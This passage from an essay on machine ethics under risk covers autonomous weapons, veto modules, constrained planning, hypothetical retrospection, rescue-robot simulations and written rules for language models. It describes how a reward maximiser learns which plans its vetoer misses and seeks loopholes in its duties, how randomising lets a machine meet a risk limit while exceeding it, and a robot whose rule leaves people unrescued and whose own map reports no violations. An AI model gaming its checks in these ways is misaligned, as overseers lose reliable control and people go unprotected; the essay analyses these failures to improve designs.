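|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

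Policy F saves more people than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like G, because the soldiers the weapons replace face no risk and enemy civilians face less than they would from a human army. Simpson and Müller would allow the weapons only if the risk to those civilians is lower, and as low as the technology permits.

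Whether the weapons make civilians safer depends on what would happen without them. If a government would have sent soldiers anyway, the weapons should be compared with a human army. If it goes to war only because robots make war easier to wage, the civilians would otherwise have been at peace, and the weapons have made them much less safe. Even if civilians are safer on average, a policy like F might put people living near one checkpoint in more danger, and the weapon's makers would owe those people a separate justification.

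Self-driving cars may also change who dies. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city next year and self-driving cars would kill 60, only ten of whom would have died anyway. The cars would save 90 people and kill 50 who would have lived. On the *ex post* view, each of the 50 has a complaint against releasing the cars, and each of the 90 has an equally strong complaint against keeping them off the road. The view therefore doesn't clearly forbid the cars unless it gives no weight to the number of people on each side.

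A constraint on the company would be much stricter. If deaths its cars cause count ten times as much as deaths it fails to prevent, it can't release the cars until they would kill fewer than ten people. That seems wrong when releasing them would cut everyone's risk by 40 per cent, which is a good reason not to apply the multiplier to the decision to release a safer product.

Better prospects for everyone are not enough to justify a design. In the surgeon case, five patients are dying and one is healthy. If the six don't yet know which of them will be healthy, each has a 5 in 6 chance of dying under a rule against killing, but only a 1 in 6 chance if a machine will take the healthy one's organs. On the *ex ante* view, the machine therefore seems better. Most people who accept safer cars would still reject it, and double effect may explain why, because the machine saves people by using the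 healthy patient's body, whereas a car saves nobody by hitting a pedestrian. So the designer needs a rule about what the machine may do to people as well as a check on everyone's overall risk.

Some contractualists try to give the designer's near-certainty more weight. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that we owe justifications to actual people, so a loss that someone will definitely suffer takes priority over one that may fall on nobody. This would explain why the company can't dismiss its ten deaths as ten tiny risks. But this priority also seems to favour a fleet with one shared flaw over a fleet with independent errors, as did a budget for the chance of at least one violation.

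Another proposal relies on facts that nobody knows yet. If one car in a million leaves the factory with a defect that is bound to kill its owner, each owner faces a one-in-a-million risk as far as anyone can tell, but one of them is already certain to die. Some philosophers think this owner can complain of a certain death. A manufacturer would then have a strong duty to look for defects that already exist, and a weaker one to guard against accidents that depend on chance.

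### How people judge machines and humans

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people hold machines to the same constraints as humans. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, ran three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching it would risk a child's life, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI.

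Seventy-two per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51 per cent about the drone. Those participants applied the same standard to the pilot, the AI and the drone, and more than 80 per cent said the missile should be launched. But they blamed humans and machines differently, depending on what the pilot or machine decided. Malle and colleagues think people see a pilot as part of a chain of command that can justify the decision, and are less ready to see a machine that way. The result on launching leaves out nearly half of those asked about the drone, so the agreement is weaker than it seems.

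People's judgments of humans and robots differ more clearly in trolley-style cases. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports three studies in which a human or a robot could sacrifice one person to save four. People blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. Their judgments of robots that looked more human were closer to their judgments of humans. This fits the idea that the constraint against sacrificing someone depends partly on who is acting, and weakens when the agent is obviously a machine.

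People may still not want robots simply to save the greatest number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people and a survey of about 19,000, in which a rescuer could save either one innocent accident victim or the two people who had caused the accident. Participants judged a robot more favourably if it saved the innocent person, and they held robots to this standard more strongly than they held humans. The rescuer kills nobody in this scenario, whereas in the trolley cases saving more people meant killing someone. The results therefore suggest that people expect a machine to take account of what the victims deserve, even if they don't expect it to avoid killing someone to save more people.

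Nine studies found that participants disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. The dislike persisted in studies where the machine's decision turned out well, so a good outcome may not be enough to win people over.

In experiments published in 2025 with 5,837 participants, people approved less of an AI doctor than of a human doctor who withdrew life support. It made no difference whether the AI made the decision or only recommended it. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support going or gave a lethal injection. The second result would be surprising if people mainly objected to machines causing death. The gap arose partly because participants thought the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself, and a hospital could address both problems.

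## Building prohibitions and caution into software

Somebody has to turn a moral duty into code, whoever owes it. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) counted 48 "ethical machines", including detailed designs as well as working programs. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) noted in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* that few of them dealt with uncertain outcomes. This gap is serious because a weapon or a hospital system needs a limit on how much risk of breaking a rule it can accept.

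### Veto modules

The simplest mechanism is a separate program that checks each proposed act and blocks the forbidden ones. Arkin's ethical governor, which his team demonstrated on a simulated drone in 2009, sat between the drone's control software and its weapons. When the control software proposed an attack, the governor first checked whether the target had been identified with enough certainty to meet a threshold set before the mission. It then blocked any attack that violated a listed prohibition, such as the one on attacking hospitals, or that the mission's orders didn't require. If an attack passed these tests, the governor looked for the weapon and release point that would do the least collateral damage, and checked that damage against a table of how much a target of that importance could justify.

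In one demonstration, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. An absolute prohibition ruled out hitting the hospital, but only the table limited the harm allowed to the people in the taxi.

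The prototype assumed that targets were identified accurately, and operators could switch off individual constraints. Arkin told Hyman, a technology writer, that researchers submit such a project and get little or no feedback, so he couldn't say whether the US Defense Department would use it. In an interview with Robohub, he described a later "intervening" governor for health care.

Barrington suggests training the veto instead of writing it by hand. One module, the maximiser, learns to earn as much reward as possible, but it can affect the world only through a second module, the vetoer. The vetoer learns to recognise unacceptable risks by their deontic weight and blocks acts that involve them. Barrington expects the maximiser to learn which acts the vetoer will block and to stop valuing them, so the pair should never turn into an ordinary maximiser of expected value.

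His main argument for a veto should also appeal to people who reject absolute constraints. Suppose there is one chance in a billion that killing a million people is the best available act, and one chance in a thousand that a machine will propose it because of a fault. Such a proposal is then about a million times more likely to come from a fault than from a correct calculation, so even a consequentialist should block it. The argument is much weaker for a single strike on a suspected combatant, because such strikes are sometimes justified and proposing one is little evidence of a fault.

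A veto could also make it safer for a machine to keep learning after its release. Learning by trial and error means trying acts that may turn out badly, and some acts are too harmful to try even once. Blocking these acts loses little, because they are very unlikely to be the best choice.

This design has a weakness, because a maximiser that learns what the vetoer blocks will also learn what the vetoer misses. If the vetoer catches 199 out of every 200 dangerous plans and the maximiser proposes 1,000 different ones, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one gets through, assuming the vetoer's mistakes are independent. Barrington accepts that a machine with duties will have a motive to look for loopholes in them. A designer could reduce the danger by limiting how many plans the machine may propose after a refusal and by having it alert a person after repeated refusals.

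A veto also needs a safe default. When the governor blocked an attack, the drone carried on with its mission. If a veto module blocks a change to a patient's drip, the old dose keeps running, which may be more dangerous than the change.

### Limits on expected deaths

A veto module judges one act at a time, but many machines have to plan a whole series of acts. Engineers usually model this as a Markov decision process. The model lists the states a machine can be in, the acts available in each, the probability that each act will lead to each other state, and the rewards. In a constrained version, the machine maximises its expected total reward while keeping the expected total of something else, such as deaths, below a limit d:

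maximise E[reward], subject to E[deaths] ≤ d

Suppose d is 0.01. The limit then allows a 1 per cent chance of killing one person, since 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. It also allows a 0.001 per cent chance of killing a thousand people, since 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01. If the second act earns slightly more reward, the machine will choose it. Other kinds of limit treat the two acts differently.

| What the designer limits | 1% chance of one death | 0.001% chance of 1,000 deaths |
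|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of any death | 1% | 0.001% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of cases | 1 death | 1 death |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% of cases | 1 death | 10 deaths |
| CVaR, worst 0.001% of cases | 1 death | 1,000 deaths |

A limit of 0.5 per cent on the chance of any death would forbid the first act and allow the second. A limit on CVaR, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, can forbid the second and allow the first, but only if that share is small enough, because the two acts have the same average over the worst 1 per cent. A designer who wants to prevent both rare catastrophes and frequent single deaths probably needs two limits, one on expected deaths and one on CVaR over a very small share of cases.

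Limits on expected deaths have another flaw, which Ronnie's six coins also exposed. A machine that can choose at random can meet the limit on average and still carry out a plan that exceeds it. Suppose a careful plan earns 10 points and kills nobody, while a fast plan earns 20 points and causes 0.04 expected deaths. A limit of 0.01 rules out the fast plan. But if the machine chooses the fast plan at random a quarter of the time, it earns 12.5 points on average and causes exactly 0.01 expected deaths. It then meets the limit, even though the fast plan carries four times the permitted risk whenever it is chosen. The simplest remedy is to forbid random choices. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) forbids them, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

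A limit also implies a value for a life, measured in points, though the designer may never have calculated it. In this example, the machine gains 10 points for 0.04 expected deaths, or 250 points per death. If the fast plan earned 100 extra points instead of 10, the value would be 2,500. With a fixed penalty, the value stays the same and the number of deaths rises with the stakes. A limit is therefore safer when people are likely to exaggerate a mission's importance, for much the same reason that Haque's floor is useful in targeting.

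But below the limit, a machine treats 0.009 expected deaths the same as none if nothing else in its design discourages deaths. A designer should therefore both limit deaths and count them as a loss in the reward, much as Barrington's rounding rule does.

### Prohibitions written in logic

Some rules are hard to express as a limit on a total. Makarova and Abbas give the example of a home-care robot that should help someone shower, take medication and have breakfast. On most days breakfast should follow the shower, and medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days. The robot may, but need not, let the person linger over coffee. A designer could encode these rules as rewards and penalties but would easily get the balance wrong. Makarova and Abbas therefore keep the reward for the mission and write the rule as a separate logical formula that includes a probability, such as a requirement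 that a robot have at least a 0.85 chance of reaching its goal without first entering a hazard.

The method starts from a policy (a choice of act for every state) that satisfies the formula. For each state in turn, it calculates the machine's probability of satisfying the formula after each available act and discards acts that fall below the required probability. If a remaining act would earn more reward than the current choice, the method switches to that act. It repeats this process until the policy stops changing.

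Makarova and Abbas proved that this process always ends with a policy that satisfies the formula and that no single permitted change can improve, though a much better policy may still exist. In a test with a robot on a six-state grid, the process stopped at a policy worth 26.03, about a third of the 78.71 that the best permitted policy was worth. Letting the method sometimes try random acts during planning helped, but on the harder of two rules for that robot, it found the best policy in at most 42 runs out of 100.

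These problems were tiny, with four and six states, and slowness is a tolerable fault in a robot that obeys its rules. It is more worrying that the method allows every act in any state from which the machine can no longer satisfy the formula. A robot that has already entered a hazard can then stay there or move into another if that earns more reward. People who have broken a promise still have duties, such as apologising and limiting the damage, and a weapon that has hit a civilian likewise needs at least a second rule against hitting more.

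The method also depends on a required probability, and Makarova and Abbas accept that any particular figure can seem arbitrary. They reply that engineers often derive such figures from the failure rates of a system's components and a broader argument about what is acceptable. That works reasonably well for a brake or a motor, but component failure rates don't determine how large a risk of killing somebody is acceptable.

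### Punishing a risk that turned out well

Barrington also proposes a different way to train the machine. Suppose a painkiller cures a headache but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the machine when the patient recovers and punishes it severely when the patient dies. Barrington would punish it for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers, because the risk was unacceptable, much as a drunk driver might be fined despite getting home safely.

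Penalizing risk rather than results helps most when bad outcomes are rare. If a headache drug kills one patient in 10,000, a machine that prescribes it 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no deaths. If it were trained only on results, as the sepsis program was, it would then learn that the drug is excellent. A penalty for the risk itself would teach it otherwise after the first prescription.

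A trainer has to know how large a risk is to penalize a machine for taking it. Barrington acknowledges that machines normally learn about risk from how often things happen, so the machine would have to learn the probabilities before anyone could train it to respect them. For a rare fatality, someone must already have data from many thousands of patients. If the trainer relies on the machine's own estimates instead, the training will reward it for underestimating risks as well as for avoiding them. The estimates should therefore come from a separate source, and someone needs to check their calibration.

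### Looking back from every outcome

A driver who took a reasonable risk and was unlucky can defend the decision afterwards, while a reckless one can't. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson built a method of choosing on this idea and called it hypothetical retrospection. Kolker and colleagues turned it into a program in 2023. It works like this:

1. List the possible outcomes of each act, with their probabilities.
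2. Imagine looking back from each outcome.
3. Ask whether a different act might have led to something better according to a given moral theory.
4. Ask whether that other act also had better prospects, according to the same theory, when the choice was made.
5. If both answers are yes, the decision is open to criticism in that outcome. Choose the act that is least likely to be open to criticism.

In Hansson's example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. They should toss the coin. Even if they lose, they can say that the chance was well worth taking, but if they take the apple, they can't defend passing it up.

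If a machine uses a single theory that scores outcomes and averages the scores, this method always agrees with maximising expected value. The act with the highest expected value had the best prospects, so the answer at step 4 is always no, and nobody can criticise the act however badly it turns out. The method therefore makes the machine no more cautious about bad luck. Its results differ from maximising expected value only when the designer adds a second theory, such as a prohibition.

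The 2023 test involved a university library system that could recommend a useful book to a student the night before an exam, but only by using data about what other students had borrowed. The recommendation raised the student's chance of passing from 30 to 54 per cent. When only passing mattered, the program recommended the book. When Kolker and colleagues added a rule against misusing data, it didn't. Under that rule, recommending the book was certain to be open to criticism, whereas staying silent was open to criticism only if the student failed, which had a 70 per cent chance.

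This verdict may be right for an exam, but the program would reach the same one if the student's life depended on the book. It counts how often a decision would be open to criticism but ignores how serious the criticism is. It therefore always chooses a 70 per cent chance of disaster over a certain but minor breach.

### The stolen insulin

The 2025 version of the method can plan a series of acts, and Kolker and colleagues illustrate it with an old dilemma. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, so his chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Stealing the insulin has four possible outcomes.

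| Outcome of stealing | Probability | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | 1 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | 1 |
| Both die | 0.10 | 2 |

Stealing causes 0.5 expected deaths, and waiting causes 0.84. If only the number of deaths matters, Hal should steal. But suppose a ban on stealing ranks equally with saving lives. Stealing is then certain to be open to criticism, because every outcome breaks the ban. Waiting is open to criticism only if Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. Under the method's rule, Hal should therefore wait, although waiting causes 0.34 more expected deaths.

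For their experiment, Kolker and colleagues added detail to the story. The delivery is now 200 minutes away, and the program chooses every ten minutes. Without insulin, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each ten-minute period and Carla has a 10 per cent chance. If Hal sets out for Carla's house, he has a 20 per cent chance of arrest. The program treats concern for Hal and concern for Carla as separate theories instead of counting deaths together.

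| What the program considers | Hal's choice | Criticism score |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's life first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's life first | Wait | 0 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, all equally | Steal | 0.237 |

The score adds up the probability of criticism under each theory. In the second and third rows, one person's life has strict priority over the other's, and the results are as extreme as Huemer's objection to strict priority suggests. Depending on whose life has priority, either any chance of saving Hal justifies any risk to Carla, or no risk to Carla is acceptable.

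Surprisingly, in the last row, the ban that stopped Hal in the simple version no longer stops him, probably because he seldom gets as far as stealing. To reach the insulin, he has to survive one ten-minute period, avoid arrest and survive another, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128, exactly the amount the ban adds to the score. If he waits, he will almost certainly die, so waiting is almost certain to be open to criticism, and this outweighs the ban's effect. But most of us would say that someone who sets out to burgle a house has already done something wrong, whether or not they die on the way.

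The method also makes the choice look easier than it is. Setting out to steal raises Hal's expected score by 1.28 and lowers Carla's by 1.10. If each death counts as −10, as in the simple version, the attempt saves a net total of less than 0.02 lives. Yet stealing scores only 0.109, while waiting must score close to 1.

Kolker and colleagues also tried a rule that allowed stealing with compensation. Hal then left the larger of two sums as compensation, and the score fell from 0.237 to 0.147, although in that run they also ranked Carla's life lower. Another option is to budget how much a machine may spend on ethics before reaching its ordinary goal. Kolker and colleagues worry that without a budget, an investment program would give a company's money to charity until the company went bankrupt. But a company could set the budget so low that it ruled out every decent plan.

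A strength of the method is that an inspector can see which outcomes are open to criticism and under which theory, and a patient's family could follow the argument. The experiment ran in under a tenth of a second, but the method's time and memory needs will probably grow exponentially with problem size, and Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Five rescue robots

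*Moral Rebel Agents* simulates rescues in which a user assigns a robot one victim to save, and the robot may come across others on the way. Each of the 1,000 scenarios used a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five square hazard zones. The robot could carry two people at a time and had to reach each victim within 45 units of time. The researchers compared five designs. In one set of runs, each step into a hazard added five units of time, and in another it added none.

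| Design | Behaviour | Assigned rescues completed, hazards slow the robot | Assigned rescues completed, hazards cost no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Pursues only the assigned victim | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Also stops for other victims | Fewest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Pursues the assigned victim but avoids hazards | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Stops for others and avoids hazards | Relatively few | 50.7% |
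| Dutiful | As above, but stops only if it can still save the assigned victim | 81.2% | 81.1% |

Only the amoral and utilitarian robots entered hazards, and the utilitarian robot did so more often. When hazards slowed the robot, avoiding them helped it arrive in time, so the rule against entering them appeared to improve its performance. When hazards caused no delay, the amoral robot completed every assigned rescue, while the deontic robot failed in 19 per cent of its assigned rescues.

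The reason is probably that a robot that never enters a hazard can't reach anyone inside one, and the five zones of 4 by 4 cells cover up to a fifth of the grid. If so, a rule meant to keep the robot safe mainly leaves the people in the most danger without rescue. That might be justified if a human crew were on board or the robot could make a fire worse, but if only the robot is at stake, the duty needs an exception for rescues.

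The utilitarian robot's poor record is weaker evidence against utilitarianism than it seems. Before each detour, the robot compares its present score with the score it would have just after picking up the extra victim. Picking somebody up adds 50 points and the trip usually subtracts only a few, so the detour nearly always looks worthwhile. The comparison leaves out the 100 points the robot will lose if the assigned victim later dies because of the delay, which a utilitarian who thought a little further ahead would include.

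The dutiful robot plans ahead by checking that it can still reach the assigned victim. When hazards caused no delay, it saved an average of 1.54 people per mission, versus 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic robot, even though it could make only one extra stop. This result supports planning ahead at least as much as keeping promises, since a robot that planned to save as many people as possible might have done just as well.

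### When the map is wrong

The three robots with a duty to avoid hazards never violated it, partly because the simulation gave them an accurate map of the hazardous cells. The test therefore shows that they followed the rule when they knew how it applied, but not how often they would break it by mistake.

Suppose a robot's sensors are slightly unreliable, and 2 per cent of the cells it marks as safe are really hazards. Over a route of 30 cells, the chance that it enters at least one hazard is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent, even though the software and the rule are the same as before. If the robot counts violations using its own map, it will still report none.

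The opposite error also leads to deaths. If the robot marks safe cells as hazards, it will leave behind people it could have saved, and it will record this as obeying the rule.

The other methods also depend on accurate information. Makarova and Abbas assume that the machine's current state and the probability of every result are known, and they leave machines with only partial information for future work. The hypothetical retrospection programs start from outcomes and probabilities that somebody has supplied. Arkin's governor would protect a hospital only if the building had been correctly identified as one. Testers should therefore deliberately introduce errors into the machine's information and count its violations against the true state of the world. They should also vary the error rate, since a rule that works well at 1 per cent may be worthless at 5 per cent.

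### Written rules for language models

Developers train language models on examples and written principles and then have to find out how the models behave, because there is no list of states and acts for a designer to filter. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude includes a few prohibitions but relies heavily on weighing competing considerations. Anthropic released it publicly on 21 January 2026, according to Lawfare.

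Anthropic generally prefers that its AI model, Claude, use judgement rather than follow rules, because a model that follows rules rigidly may apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. It makes an exception for some especially high-stakes behaviours, where it values rules for being predictable, transparent and easy to test. No instruction can change these rules, which Anthropic calls hard constraints. One forbids Claude from helping to create biological weapons.

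The constitution reserves hard constraints for flagrant cases, in which Claude would knowingly be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely that it would be. This sets a threshold of likelihood without giving it a number. If any chance of helping a weapon-maker were enough to trigger a constraint, Claude would have to refuse almost every chemistry lesson.

Below the threshold, Claude is supposed to weigh costs against benefits, including the likelihood, severity and reversibility of the harm and the number of people affected. It is also supposed to consider two factors that consequentialists often reject. Harm that Claude causes directly counts for more than harm that somebody else does with its help, and consent matters when only the user is at risk. The first factor works like the extra weight k on harm that a machine does itself, although Anthropic doesn't give a number for it.

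For requests that might be dangerous, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. Claude can't tell who is lying, so it should choose the best single reply to all of them. Some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the harm they could do is small.

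This is the break-even calculation again. If a share q of users would do harm H with the answer and each of the others would gain B, Claude should refuse when

q × H > (1 − q) × B

H has to be more than 999 times B if q is one in a thousand, and about a million times B if q is one in a million. A recipe for a deadly virus easily meets that threshold, but advice on which cleaning products not to mix doesn't.

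For small risks, weighing harms against benefits can be much stricter than the hard constraint. A 1 per cent chance that a user wants to build a biological weapon is not "quite likely", so the constraint doesn't apply, but the weighing still leads Claude to refuse. The constraint is useful when Claude can see what it would be doing but somebody has offered an apparently excellent reason to do it. An estimate of the benefits can be wrong or dishonest, and under the constraint Claude refuses regardless of that estimate.

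Imagining 1,000 users also suits a machine better than a person, because Claude, like Tenenbaum's lift operator, faces the same choice many times. Anthropic adds that thinking in terms of policies can help when a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Such splitting is a version of the problem that made a running risk budget attractive.

The constitution also states that refusing is never automatically safe, since an unhelpful answer can deprive someone of information or support they need. It adds that Claude needn't act as the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude have their own safeguards. Those safeguards are a fair reason for a model to be less cautious, provided they don't fail in the same cases as the model.

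Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, from September 2026, failing a task is preferable to breaking a rule. The rescue robots give a rough idea of how often that preference could lead to failure. When hazards caused no delay, the deontic robot failed in about one assigned rescue in five because completing the rescue would have broken its rule. Whether that was acceptable depended entirely on what the rule protected. The preference makes most sense for rules that protect people from the machine, such as one against switching off its monitoring, and much less for rules that merely protect equipment.

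### Testing what the models choose

A model might not follow its written rules, so developers also have to test its choices. They can check for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing. In 2025, the psychologist Vanessa Cheung and two colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to several language models, including GPT-4o, and to a representative sample of Americans. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better outcome, the models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did.

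A second experiment suggested that this was not respect for constraints. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. Cheung and colleagues traced both tendencies to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

At least one newer model has a similar weakness. In lottery tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, the layout of the question changed how the model valued a gamble. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of which rule a model follows, or whether it follows one.

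A better test would put each case to the model several times. For a triage system, the tester could ask whether to treat a patient and then whether to leave her untreated. If the model answers "no" to both, its answers are inconsistent rather than cautious, and a hospital couldn't act on them. The tester could also switch which option happens if the model does nothing, then change only the probability that the patient is ill to see where the choice flips. Finally, the tester could give the model control of a simulated drug pump to see if it does what it advised.
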